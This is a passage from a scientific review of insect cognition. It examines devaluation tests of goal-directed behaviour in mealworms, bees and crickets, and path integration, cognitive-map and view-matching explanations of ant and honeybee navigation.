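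A behavioural test can only exclude alternative explanations that somebody has thought of. The ants' choices matched the Bayesian prediction, and would still look like evidence that ants represent uncertainty if Webb's group had not thought to send some of them on a longer walk. A new test could also undermine any result that now seems to show an insect acting to achieve an outcome, so it matters how many simpler explanations the experimenters have ruled out and whether people who doubt the result chose which ones to test.

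## Whether insects act on the current value of an outcome

Experimenters have spoiled rewards for mealworms, honeybees, crickets and fruit flies, and in each case at least some of the insects then responded less to whatever used to lead to the reward. Only the mealworms had to act to get the reward. The bees, crickets and flies had learned that a smell comes before a reward, so their results can show that insects keep track of what a reward is worth, but not that they choose an action because of that value.

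### Mealworms and apple

Dissegna and colleagues kept mealworms about 3 cm long without food for two days, then placed them in a Y-shaped maze of white plastic with two identical 3 cm arms. When a larva reached the end of the correct arm, the experimenter let it through a door to eat from a slice of apple for 30 seconds. If it reached the end of the other arm, it got nothing. The correct arm was on the left for some larvae and on the right for others.

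In each training session a larva made 15 trips with only one arm open, ten to the arm with apple and five to the empty arm. It then had five trials with both arms open, and passed if it chose the apple arm at least four times. After the first session the larvae chose the apple arm on 60% of trials, which is not reliably better than chance. By the end of the day they chose it on 85%, and all 27 had passed. The next day 20 of the 27 passed again. Only those 20 continued, and Dissegna and colleagues randomly split them into two groups of ten.

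They then taught the larvae to dislike a food in a separate dish. Each larva in the experimental group sat in a small paper funnel, ate apple for 30 seconds and got a drop of lemon on its mouth. The experimenter repeated this until the larva backed into the funnel and stayed there for three minutes, which took two or three rounds. The control larvae went through the same procedure with wheat bran, the food they had grown up on, so only the experimental group learned to dislike apple. Nothing unpleasant had happened to either group in the maze.

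Back in the maze, each larva had five trials with both arms open and no food. On the first trial, all ten controls went to the end of the trained arm, but none of the ten apple-averse larvae did. Over all five trials, the apple-averse larvae averaged 14.5% and the controls 58%.

The argument depends on the first trial, before any larva had found the arms empty. On that trial, a larva relying on a stored value for the trained turn would have made that turn, as the controls did. Empty visits quickly changed the controls' behaviour. If all of them chose the trained arm on the first trial and they averaged 58% over all five, they chose it on only about 48% of the other four.

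A devaluation index makes it easier to compare results like these:

index = (valued − devalued) / (valued + devalued)

"Valued" is how often animals respond when the outcome has kept its value, and "devalued" is how often they respond when it has lost it. The index is 0 if devaluation makes no difference and 1 if it abolishes the response. For the mealworms' averages it is

(58 − 14.5) / (58 + 14.5) = 43.5 / 72.5 = 0.6

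and for the first trial it is 1. The index has its limits. Response rates of 5.8% and 1.45% would also give 0.6, and it takes no account of how many animals there were.

The 0% is lower than it should be if the larvae had only lost interest in apple. A larva that no longer cared about apple would have no reason to prefer either arm, so it should still pick the trained arm about half the time. The chance that ten such larvae would all avoid it is about one in a thousand (0.5^10). One explanation is that the larvae had come to avoid apple. Another is that Dissegna and colleagues scored a larva 0 both when it chose the other arm and when it had not reached the end of either arm after five minutes, so some of the zeros may be larvae that made no choice.

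Larvae that stayed put may have been avoiding an apple they expected to be unpleasant, or they may have lost their appetite in general. There is some evidence against a general loss of appetite, since the controls had also been given lemon and still set off for the apple. In a pilot experiment, larvae that had been put off one food also still approached and accepted another. But separate counts of wrong turns and of larvae that went nowhere would show how much of the result was a choice.

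Ten larvae per group are enough to rule out luck when the difference is this large. If devaluation had no effect and ten of the 20 larvae chose the trained arm, the chance that those ten would be exactly the ten controls is one in 184,756. Leaving out the seven larvae that forgot their training does not bias the comparison, because the remaining larvae were randomly assigned to groups afterwards.

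A small experiment in one laboratory can't rule out a systematic error. An experimenter who handles larvae one at a time, and knows which of them have had lemon with their apple, could influence them without meaning to. An independent group should repeat the experiment with handlers who don't know which larvae are which. The repeat could be small. If the effect is as strong as it looks, even five larvae per group would give a result that would occur by chance only once in 252 tries.

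### Rewards that follow a smell

The honeybee experiments show how easily a devaluation test can go wrong. Ayestaran, Giurfa and de Brito Sanchez (2010), in *Toxic but Drank*, strapped bees into small tubes and taught them that an odour comes before sugar. They then fed the bees quinine or another harmful substance. Some bees tasted the sugar just before each dose, and others had the sugar and the doses at separate times. Ninety minutes later, the researchers counted how many bees extended the proboscis in response to the odour and to the sugar.

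If the bees had come to dislike the sugar because the harmful substance followed it, only the group given the two together should have responded less. When the sugar was fructose, both groups responded less, as expected if the substance had just made them ill.

The results with sucrose, a more attractive sugar, are even harder to explain by a change in value. *Devaluation of sucrose 1 M*, a figure from the same study covering 319 bees, shows that every bee still extended its proboscis to sucrose after the harmful substances. Their responses to the odour fell anyway. The experimenters' own measure therefore showed no loss in the sugar's value that could explain the weaker responses to the odour.

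Ten years later, in *Degradation of an appetitive olfactory memory via devaluation of sugar reward*, Lai, Despouy and colleagues avoided the problem of illness by waiting longer to test the bees. In the main experiment, they fed the bees sugar after the quinine and tested the survivors more than 21 hours later. Quinine does harm bees, since about 80% of those fed quinine and then no sugar died within four hours, compared with about 60% of those fed water and then no sugar.

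Of 249 bees, the 204 that had learned the odour went into five groups of 36 to 46. One group tasted fructose on the antennae and then drank quinine, four times. Another group had the same amounts of both, but separately. Two groups had water instead of quinine, and the last was untreated. The next day, 56% of the bees that had fructose and quinine together extended the proboscis to fructose, compared with 91% of the untreated bees and 74% to 83% of the other groups.

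Lai and colleagues counted the bees that responded to the trained odour but not to a new one. These made up 27% of the bees that had fructose and quinine together, 65% of the untouched bees and between 52% and 56% of the other groups. The devaluation index for the odour is therefore 0.42 against the untouched bees and 0.32 to 0.36 against the other groups, which are the fairer comparison because they had been through similar handling. Illness alone does not explain the drop, since bees that drank the same quinine at other times still remembered the odour.

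Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure with 30 bees per group and injected some of them with drugs that block particular receptors in the brain. A high dose of a drug that blocks serotonin receptors protected the memory of the odour. But this time the groups did not differ significantly in their response to fructose, even though most of the groups that had fructose with quinine again responded less to the odour. Perhaps the fructose test is too coarse, since a hungry bee either sticks out its proboscis or doesn't. Still, the researchers could not show that the reward had lost value, and the rest of the argument depends on that.

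The bees probably connect the odour with fructose, and the fructose with what happened later. If so, an insect's memory of an odour can include what the odour leads to.

Crickets provide the clearest evidence that training can remove an insect's sensitivity to the current value of an outcome. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which crickets went without water for three days and then smelled an odour just before getting a drop of water. Some crickets had four of these pairings, five minutes apart, and others had four a day for three days. Before the test, the experimenters let the crickets drink until they stopped. Each cricket then walked around an arena with two odour sources under gauze, and the experimenters measured how long it explored each one.

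After the short training, crickets that had drunk their fill showed no significant preference for the odour they had learned to associate with water, but after the long training they preferred it as much as crickets that had not been allowed to drink.

How the pairings were spread over days also mattered. Crickets given 12 pairings in one day, or six a day for two days, remained at least partly sensitive to the value of water. Only training spread over three days made them insensitive. The crickets changed somewhere between four and 12 drops of water, far fewer than the few hundred rewarded presses after which rats can form a habit.

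Mizunami explains the change with two routes through the cricket's brain. One leads directly from the odour to the response. The other runs through neurons that release the chemical octopamine and signal that water is worth having. Early in training, the cricket responds only if both routes are active, and the octopamine neurons become inactive once it has drunk enough. With more training, the direct route becomes strong enough to produce the response on its own. This explanation predicts that a drug that blocks octopamine will stop the response after short training but not after long training, and the experimenters found this.

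Mizunami calls the later response habitual, though it differs from habits in rats, which weaken outside the place where they were learned. Crickets trained in the light for one day responded less in the dark, but those trained for three days responded equally in both. Mizunami also knows of no other animal in which longer Pavlovian training has removed sensitivity to value, so it isn't clear how far the result applies, even among insects.

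Fruit flies behave like the crickets did after short training. Mizunami describes a 2019 study in which Senapati and colleagues paired an odour with sugar or water and found that flies responded less to the odour after having their fill of that reward.

Letting an animal eat or drink its fill has a drawback that pairing the mealworms' food with lemon doesn't have. If a cricket's memory of an odour is tied to thirst, thirst might switch its response on and drinking might switch it off, without the cricket working out what the odour leads to. *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* reports that drinking to satiation does not change untrained crickets' odour preferences or make crickets less able to respond to a learned odour. These checks address cruder effects of drinking, but the memory could still be tied to thirst. This explanation is harder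 to apply to the mealworms, because both groups were hungry when training began and differed afterwards in which food they had tasted with lemon.

### Could a link between place and food explain the mealworms?

The most serious objection to the mealworm result is that the larvae may have learned only that one arm goes with apple, and nothing about their own turning. They would then have been drawn to that arm while they liked apple and repelled by it when they didn't. This Pavlovian response would produce the same 0% and 100%.

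The objection is hard to dismiss because Dissegna and colleagues adapted conditioned place preference, a procedure in which an animal comes to favour a place where it has had food or a drug. They acknowledge that most researchers explain such preferences by Pavlovian learning. Simões, Ott and Niven (2011) similarly note in *Associative olfactory learning in the desert locust, Schistocerca gregaria* that when an insect has to move to the place where it gets the reward, its training may combine Pavlovian learning with learning from the effects of its own actions.

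Dissegna and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that their larvae learned an action. The apple came only after the larva had reached the end of the arm, so it could not have drawn the larva there. The arms were also identical, so neither had a distinctive feature that could become attractive. Research on rats gives the second reason some support. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reviews experiments showing that rats tend to learn a place when there are plenty of landmarks around the maze, and a turn when there are few. If larvae are similar, the plain white maze should have made them more likely to learn a turn.

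Neither the identical-looking arms nor the door proves that the larvae remembered the maze. A larva may be able to tell apart arms that look identical to a person. The door hid the apple from sight, but every rewarded trip had ended with apple at the same end of the maze, and some of the smell may have lingered. If so, larvae that had learned to dislike apple would avoid that arm, and the controls would approach it, without either group remembering anything about the maze.

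The training results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea. After ten trips to apple in the first session, hungry larvae chose the apple arm only 60% of the time, so any smell there can't have attracted them much. But they could still have learned to follow a faint smell during training. Cleaning the maze between trials, or swapping the two arms before the test, would settle whether they did.

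A subtler version of the objection would apply even in a perfectly clean maze. A larva that bends to the left can presumably feel itself bending, and that feeling has regularly come before apple. The feeling could then work as a cue, as an odour does for a bee. Once the larva started to turn left, the feeling would encourage it to continue if it liked apple and discourage it if it didn't. The larva would have linked a sensation to a food without knowing that turning gets the food.

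Dissegna and colleagues also argue that a Pavlovian explanation would make their result more remarkable, because even unlearned approach responses would then be under goal-directed control. This doesn't follow, because Pavlovian responses are often sensitive to the value of the reward and still fail the instrumental criterion. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) studied rats that saw a lever appear before food. Some rats in this procedure go to the lever and others go to where the food will arrive. Keefer and colleagues note that in recent studies the rats that went to the food's location responded to devaluation, while those that went to the lever did not. A rat can therefore pass a devaluation test with a response that it didn't need to make to get the food.

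To answer the objection, an experimenter has to change what the larva's action does, for example by reversing its effect. Suppose the larva can smell apple behind a mesh at the end of the left arm, but gets to eat only if it enters the right arm. A larva that learns what its turns lead to will go right, while one that is simply drawn to apple will keep going left and go hungry, like the chicks that ran after a retreating food bowl.

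Contingency degradation is tricky to arrange in a maze, because putting apple in both arms could remove the preference for the left arm even in a larva that doesn't know what its turns achieve. It would be better to give the free apple in the starting chamber between trials. The left arm would still end in apple on every visit, so it should keep much of its attraction, but a larva that knew its turn made little difference to whether it ate would have less reason to turn left.

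In this version, free apple would fill the larvae up, so a control group would need just as much of another food. The free apple would also make the starting chamber a signal for apple, which can weaken other Pavlovian links. A decline in left turns would therefore be only moderate evidence of goal-directed action.

The cleanest design would have the insect make two different movements at the same spot, such as pushing a bar left for one food and right for another. If spoiling one food reduced only the push that used to earn it, the insect's attraction to a place could not explain the change, because both pushes happen in the same place. The feeling of pushing left could still act as a cue, so a determined critic would also want the reversal test.

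None of the insect experiments described here includes contingency degradation or a reversed action. The mealworm experiment is good evidence that an insect's choice of route can depend on what it has learned about the food since training, which a simple habit would not allow. But it does not yet show that the larvae turn left because they know that turning left gets them apple. Dissegna and colleagues make the even stronger claim that the larvae evaluate options and weigh costs against benefits, but their experiment changed the value of one food, in a maze where the only alternative was an empty arm.

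### What it means when an animal fails

If another group repeats the mealworm experiment and the larvae keep turning towards apple, they may be acting from habit, or the devaluation may not have worked. Goal-directed larvae would also keep turning towards apple if they still liked it.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can wrongly conclude that an outcome has lost its value even when they study people, who can tell them what they want. Two earlier studies trained people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Most participants kept pressing for that snack, and the researchers concluded that a single day of training had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many participants still wanted the snack. They may, for example, have planned to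 eat it later, or stopped eating early because they worried about looking greedy.

The experimenters therefore replaced the snacks with money. For either one day or three, students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount. The experimenters then announced that one of the two would now cost the students money, and tested them without giving any rewards. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing, and most of the other 36 changed it a little in the right direction. If anything, longer training made the students less habitual, as 40 of the 52 with three days of training clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day.

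The students who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the spoiled outcome as less unpleasant, with a correlation of 0.32 between how well the devaluation had worked and how much behaviour changed. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two snack studies, they found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between the change in how much people liked the snack and the change in their pressing. The drop in people's hunger made no detectable difference. The correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably accounts for only part of the apparent habits. But they do show that experimenters need to check whether liking fell in each individual, as well as on average across the group.

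Insects can't rate a food on a scale, but researchers can test whether it has lost its value by seeing whether the insect refuses it. In the mealworm experiment, each larva was given apple and lemon until it retreated for three minutes, so the check covered every individual. In the bee experiments, researchers checked whether bees still extended the proboscis to the sugar, and sometimes they did so as readily as before. If those bees had also kept responding to the odour, someone might have concluded that they had formed a habit, when in fact the reward had never lost its value.

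An unchanged response does not prove a habit, even when the devaluation works. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that inferring a habit from the absence of an effect treats a null result as a finding. The animal may be confused, or something may have impaired its ability to use what it knows. The devaluation may also have changed the wrong feature of the reward. If a rat presses a lever because pellets relieve its hunger, making it dislike their taste may not affect the pressing, even though the rat is thinking about the pellets.

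Turner and Balleine wanted direct evidence of a habit, so they trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals, a steady light with background noise and a flashing light with clicks. During each signal, a different lever earned the same sugar pellets. They then made half the rats ill after eating the pellets. In a test without rewards, these rats pressed about as much as the others, so they were ignoring the value of the pellets. They still pressed the correct lever for each signal, so they weren't confused. The signals were controlling specific responses, which is what a habit is supposed to involve. When the pellets returned, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the others, which confirmed that the illness had made the pellets less valuable to them.

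In a second experiment, one of the two signals led to rewards only half the times it appeared during the last three training sessions. The rats became sensitive to devaluation when that signal was on but stayed insensitive when the other was on. The same rat could therefore switch between goal-directed and habitual behaviour within minutes.

The results from the long-trained crickets meet these standards fairly well. These crickets preferred the trained odour to another one, so they were not just wandering in confusion. Weak devaluation doesn't easily explain their preference either, because crickets with less training also drank until they stopped, and they lost their preference. The octopamine drug provides separate evidence, because it affected the short-trained crickets but not the long-trained ones, and nobody had changed how thirsty they were. The cricket tests did not include a second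 signal and a second response, as Turner and Balleine's did.

Mealworms could be used to test for both habitual and goal-directed control. A larva could be trained over several days to turn left in the light and right in the dark, always for apple. If it then came to dislike apple but kept making the correct turn in each condition, it would have a habit in the full sense. If larvae trained for only a day stopped turning once they disliked apple, the species would have shown both kinds of control in the same maze. An inability to act on the food's current value would then not explain why the long-trained larvae kept turning.

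## Whether navigating ants and bees aim at a place they cannot see

A mealworm in a small maze may be able to smell where its food is, but a desert ant can't perceive its nest for most of the way home from a foraging trip. These trips can be up to 1,200 m long, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*. To get home reliably, the ant must have some internal record to steer by. Researchers test what the record contains by moving the animal, altering its body or blocking its route, and then watching where it goes.

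These experiments test whether an animal has a stored target. Navigation researchers have mostly not studied whether the animal would abandon that target if the food there lost its value.

### A running sum of steps

Path integration needs the direction and length of each stretch of a journey. Ants get direction mainly from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. If d is the length of a stretch and θ is its compass bearing, measured clockwise from north, the ant's position relative to the nest is

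east = sum of (d × sin θ)

north = sum of (d × cos θ)

An ant's home vector is the direction and distance back to its nest. Suppose an ant leaves the nest and walks 8 m north, then 6 m east. Reversing both displacements gives 8 m south and 6 m west, so the home vector is √(8² + 6²) = 10 m long and points roughly south-west. The ant can run straight along this line even though it has never walked there before.

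Suppose an experimenter carries the ant 5 m east before letting it go. The ant took no steps while it was carried, so its sum hasn't changed. It starts 11 m east and 8 m north of the nest, runs 6 m west and 8 m south, and begins searching 5 m east of the nest.

Real ants behave much like this. Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng (2017), in *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, say that ants taken from a feeder to unfamiliar ground follow all or part of their home vector, depending on the species and conditions, and then search in ever larger loops. In their own experiment, Australian desert ants followed the vector for longer on their first trip to the feeder than after two days of using the route.

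The ant in the example steers by a stored target that persists without any cue from the nest. But it doesn't need to know anything about the nest as a place. A controller could do the same by keeping two running totals, moving in whichever direction brought both closer to zero, and starting a search when they got there. This is still feedback control, except that the error comes from memory instead of the eyes.

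In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 m along a channel from the nest to a feeder, caught them there, and glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs short. The ants then ran home along a parallel channel, and the experimenters recorded where each ant stopped running steadily and started pacing back and forth. They tested the ants again after the ants had walked from the nest to the feeder on their altered legs. The table gives the median distance for 25 ants in each test.

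| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Already altered on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m (unaltered) | |

An ant that walked out on normal legs needs the same number of steps to bring its running sum back to zero, so it goes too far if it returns on stilts and stops short if it returns on stumps. The errors disappeared when the ants' legs were the same length in both directions, so injury is unlikely to have caused them.

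The distances don't quite fit a simple count of steps. Wittlinger and his colleagues measured strides in other ants of 13.0 mm on normal legs, 14.8 mm on stilts and 8.6 mm on stumps. If distance were proportional to stride length, the ants should have stopped at about 11.6 m on stilts and 6.7 m on stumps. Faster ants take longer strides, so the experimenters could raise the prediction for stilts to 14.25 m by assuming that those ants ran at 0.48 m per second, but they had timed those ants at only 0.29 m per second.

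According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, the ants can also measure distance by how fast the ground seems to pass beneath them. The ground would seem to pass more slowly to an ant on stilts and faster to one on stumps, which might explain why both groups missed by more than expected from their strides. However, Wittlinger and his colleagues thought this visual measure played little part. Either way, the two-total controller would make the same mistakes as the ants if its measure of distance depended on its legs.

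### Shortcuts and forced detours

Researchers have often treated a new shortcut between two familiar places as the sign of a cognitive map, a single internal representation of how places lie relative to one another. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a simulated ant that takes such shortcuts without a map. Whenever it finds food, it stores the current value of its running sum. To return there, it subtracts its present sum from the stored one and walks the difference.

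Suppose food A is 10 m north of the nest and food B is 10 m east. The simulated ant has visited each from the nest but has never walked between them. One day it goes to A and finds nothing, which reduces its motivation to visit A and lets the motivation to visit B take over:

B − present sum = (10 east, 0 north) − (0 east, 10 north) = 10 east, 10 south

It therefore walks 14 m south-east, straight to B. The program can't compare two stored places, but it doesn't need to, because the walk to A already supplied one of the numbers.

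The simulated ant also changes its destination, but only after finding A empty. Although this resembles sensitivity to value, a devaluation test depends on the first choice, which the ant makes before it finds A empty.

An experimenter can also force an animal off its course. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) trained honeybees to fly 12.4 m to a feeder in a tunnel with patterned walls, which make a short flight seem much longer. They then caught bees leaving the hive and put them in another tunnel that made them fly the first 2 m up to 45 degrees off course. A camera below the exit filmed which way they turned.

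The bees turned back as soon as they could. Their individual headings varied widely, but as a group they centred on the place where the feeder would have been. The headings of recruits also centred there, although these bees had never been to the feeder and had only followed a waggle dance, in which a returning forager signals the direction and distance of food.

It is less clear whether the bees were aiming at a position or just resuming a direction. After a 2 m detour at 45 degrees, a bee is 1.4 m to one side and still has 11 m to go forwards. It has to turn back 45 degrees to resume its original direction, and about 7 degrees more to aim at the feeder. Hadjitofi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which the bees did. A controller that stored only a compass bearing, without keeping a running sum, could therefore pass this test.

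Bees often refused to fly through the tunnel when the detour was 60 or 90 degrees. They flew back and forth near the release point, with their bodies pointing roughly towards the feeder's supposed position. They may have been unable to take a route that led so far from their target, but they also had no way of knowing that the tunnel would let them out.

### Honeybees released in the wrong place

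Menzel and colleagues published the best-known displacement experiment on honeybees in 2005. As Cruse and Wehner describe it, the bees spent three to six days getting to know the area around the hive and then learned to visit a feeder. The experimenters caught them as they were about to fly home, carried them to another part of the area, and tracked their flights with harmonic radar, which follows a small transponder attached to each bee.

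*The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* divides what followed into three stages. The bees first flew in the direction and for the distance that would have taken them home from the feeder, then searched. Finally, they flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although they could see neither from where this last flight began.

The first two stages are what path integration predicts, but the third isn't. At the end of its first flight the bee's running sum is zero, as though it were home. A bee with a map could instead identify its position from its surroundings and calculate

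course = position of goal − own position

The goal could be any place on the map, including the feeder, and being carried in a dark box wouldn't stop the bee from heading there once it had recognised where it was.

Cruse and Wehner propose that the bee has stored a direction of travel with each familiar landmark. It searches until it happens to meet one, then flies in the stored direction, which leads home or to another landmark. Their simulated bee gets home this way even when it starts from the wrong place.

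The bees that went to the feeder first are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner suggest that the motivations to go home and to go to the feeder alternate. To see how this could work, suppose the feeder is 300 m east of the hive and the release site is 200 m north of the feeder. After flying 300 m west, the bee is 200 m north of the hive. Landmarks there direct it 200 m south. Its running sum is zero, so its memory of the feeder directs it 300 m east. If the two influenced its flight in proportion to their distances, the bee would go 300 m east and 200 m south, and reach the feeder without having worked out where the feeder was. However, Cruse and Wehner say they can't explain why the motivation to visit the feeder should be active in a bee that is on its way home.

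Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, tested the landmark explanation by anaesthetising bees for six hours to slow their internal clocks. A bee that stores directions as compass bearings has to read them from the sun, which moves, so it also needs to know the time. With a slowed clock, it should fly the wrong way from every landmark it recognises, whereas a bee steering by how places lie relative to one another should recover once it notices its mistake.

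In the first experiment, the anaesthetised bees set off in an average direction 62 degrees away from that of the controls. Of the 24 anaesthetised bees, 19 got back to the hive, compared with 11 of 13 controls. In the second experiment, which included a prominent row of bushes, both groups set off in about the same direction, and 10 of 12 anaesthetised bees and 7 of 8 controls got back.

The proportions that got home are weaker evidence than they look, because many bees with a faulty compass might have got home anyway. If a bee is 300 m from the hive and flies 300 m in a straight line that is 62 degrees off, it ends up about 309 m from the hive. But if it checks its direction at every landmark, with the same error each time, it gets 0.47 m closer for each metre it flies (cos 62° = 0.47) and spirals in after flying about 2.1 times the direct distance.

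The length of the journey is a better test. Cheeseman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far or how long the bees flew after the initial stage, though the groups were small. Their own analysis of the proportions favoured "no effect" by 3.5 to 1 over an effect of any size, but by only 1.05 to 1 over an effect of at most 20%. This is reasonable evidence against a severe impairment, but almost none against a mild one.

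### Whether matching views is enough

Thirteen researchers, including Webb, replied that the experiment had excluded only one of the alternatives to a map. In *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) argue that insects can steer by comparing what they see with a remembered view, without using the sun. In the simplest version, the bee turns until the two views match as well as possible. For each angle θ, the mismatch is

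mismatch(θ) = √(average over the image of (current view turned by θ − remembered view)²)

Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline around the site and reduced it to the resolution of a bee's eye. They compared the views from two release sites with the view from the feeder towards the hive. At both sites, the best match was close to the direction of the hive, so a bee could have set a roughly correct course without knowing where it was.

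Both of those sites were in the second experiment, the one with the bushes. Cheeseman and colleagues ran the first experiment where the skyline rose by no more than two degrees, about the limit of what a bee can make out. Cheung and colleagues point out that a flying bee also sees the ground, and both groups think that landscape features guided the bees home. They disagree about whether a bee needs a map to use those features. To settle this, someone would have to calculate which way view matching would send a bee from each point on its recorded flight, and check whether the bee went that way.

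Cheung and colleagues also suggest that the anaesthetic erased the home vector instead of slowing the clock. The direction the anaesthetised bees should have taken with a slow clock was also the direction of the feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 in the first experiment and 7 of the 12 in the second initially flew that way. Fred Dyer, who co-signed the letter, had been more positive about the result when he spoke to Scientific American. He thought it was good evidence against the idea that bees add vectors tied to the sun, but not good evidence for a map.

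Menzel has continued to defend the experiment. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* repeats that bees relying on the shifted sun compass would have ended up to the east. This doesn't answer the objection that the bees might have been matching views. Shifting their clocks with artificial daylight instead of an anaesthetic would at least show whether the drug had erased the home vector.

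*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a drone can find its way home while storing little information. The drone took panoramic images during a short flight around its starting point. It used path integration to label each image with the direction and distance of home, and a small neural network learned to predict those labels from the images. The drone could then fly far away, return by path integration and use the network to correct the accumulated error.

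The drone got within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 m with a network of only 3.4 kilobytes. With a 42-kilobyte network, it succeeded on 70% of windy flights of 200 to 600 m. In an indoor arena, the experimenters started it from various points at the edge, facing in different directions, and it returned home all 48 times using the network alone.

The network gives the direction home relative to what the camera sees, so a wrong clock wouldn't affect it. A bee that navigated this way could pass the clock-shift test using only a memory that links views to the direction home. It would have to have learned a wide area, because in simulated forests the drone's homing was reliable only within the area it had learned and, in some forests, up to 2.5 times as far out. Since the network has learned only one destination, a bee that went to the feeder first would need a second set of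 links, from views to the direction of the feeder.

The evidence against a map is stronger in ants. *Ant Navigation* describes desert ants that use one habitual route from the nest to food and a different one back. When experimenters put a homing ant down anywhere on its homeward route, it followed the route to the nest, but when they put it down on its outward route, it behaved as though lost, although it had been there many times. An ant with a map should have been able to work out where it was from the outward route. A controller with two separate sets of responses to views, one for leaving and one for returning, would behave as the ants did.

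Some positions fall between a full map and a single home vector. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* that walking bumblebees can store several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home. The researchers call these abilities requirements of a "vector-based mental map", which is more modest than a map of the whole landscape.

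Later radar work on honeybees also fits this intermediate view. *Navigation outside of the box* describes bees that knew one feeder, learned of another from a dance, and sometimes flew directly between the two. How often they took the shortcut depended on the distance and angle between the feeders, and on the effort of the flight. Cruse and Wehner's subtraction could produce such a shortcut, with the dance supplying the vector for the second feeder, but another process would have to weigh the effort.

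The target may still be a remembered position rather than the hive itself. *Machine Vision-Based Quantification of Colony-Level Homing Adaptation in Apis mellifera*, from September 2026, reports that fewer bees got home after experimenters moved a hive's entrance. The bees seem to have returned to the old position first and then searched nearby.

A perfect map would show a bee where things are, but not which of them is worth visiting. To test whether bees choose a destination by the current value of its food, an experimenter could train them to visit two feeders with different sugars, teach them inside the hive to dislike one sugar, and release them somewhere between the feeders. If they flew straight to the feeder with the other sugar on the first attempt, their choice would depend on that value. A bee with only a list of vectors could pass as easily as a bee with a map, provided that each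 vector was linked to the food at its end.

### Learning a route that leads nowhere

An animal that chooses its actions by their expected results has to learn what leads where, possibly long before the knowledge is useful. A learner that stores only the values of actions can't do this on an unrewarded journey. If an action starts with a value of 0 and brings a reward of 0, the correction rule leaves its value at 0 + a × (0 − 0) = 0. Researchers therefore look for latent learning, which happens without a reward and shows up in behaviour only later.

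In his doctoral thesis, Clement (2023) reports experiments he ran with Sebastian Schwarz and Antoine Wystrach on desert ants near Seville. They caught ants that had almost reached the nest, whose home vectors were therefore nearly zero, and released them on unfamiliar ground at least 100 m away. The ants wandered for 21.5 m on average before reaching the edge of a circle with a 3 m radius. The experimenters then took them either to the nest or to a second unfamiliar place before releasing them again in the middle of the circle.

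On the second release, the ants repeated parts of their own earlier wandering. The researchers cut the paths into short segments, added up the distances between matching points and found that each ant's second path was closer to its own first path than to other ants' first paths. This was true even of the ants that had gone from the circle only to another unfamiliar place. Their first route had not been rewarded with food, arrival at the nest or progress along a home vector.

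Stored values learned from reward can't explain this, but the ants still may not have known where the route led. An ant could link each view to the movement it made there and repeat the movement when it saw the view again. This would be a response to a cue, like a habit except that no reward was needed to form it.

The ants' failures support this explanation. Clement released some of them in the middle of the circle up to ten times in a row. Whenever they reached the edge, he took them to the nest, but they never learned to walk straight to the edge. Some followed their old paths round in circles. Clement concludes that the ants had no map, since they couldn't improve their route even when they could see the goal.

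The conclusion about maps is reasonable, but the edge may not have looked like a goal to the ants. It led to the nest only because a person picked them up there. Their path integrators also indicated that the nest was in the middle of the circle, where they had started with a home vector near zero. A goal-directed ant that relied on its path integrator would have kept going back to the middle too. The failure shows that the ants did not learn an unusual link between an action and its outcome in ten trials, not that they can't learn such links.

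Clement's group also found when ants use these memories. They repeatedly caught ants in the middle of the circle, kept them in a vial for a minute and let them go. Ants that had been released at a different spot each time kept returning to the middle, where they had done most of their walking. Those released exactly where they had been caught carried on searching further out. A sudden change of view seems to make ants use their earlier route again.

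Their model explains this with two memories of how familiar each view is. Both grow by 35% of the remaining distance to 1 with each exposure, but a sudden change of view resets the short-term one to 0. The difference between them determines how strongly the ant follows the route:

pull of the route = long-term familiarity − short-term familiarity

On the first journey the two memories grow together, so the difference between them is 0 and the ant searches freely. Suppose an experimenter moves the ant after it has seen a view once. Its long-term memory of the view is 0.35 and its short-term memory is 0, so the pull is 0.35. If the ant circles back and sees the view again, the long-term memory rises to 0.58 and the short-term memory to 0.35, and the pull falls to 0.23. After another circle, the pull is 0.15. The simulated ant gradually stops following the route and escapes, as the real ants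 did.

The model also accounts for an older result that could pass for goal-directed behaviour. In *Running paths to nowhere* (Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues, 2019), ants repeated part of a familiar homeward route without being allowed to reach the nest. After several repetitions they began to stray from the route, as if they had noticed that it no longer took them home. In the model, this happens because the short-term memory catches up with the long-term one, and the model contains no record of what the route leads to. To use such a decline in route-following as evidence of goal-directedness, an experimenter needs a control group that repeats the route just as often but reaches the nest.

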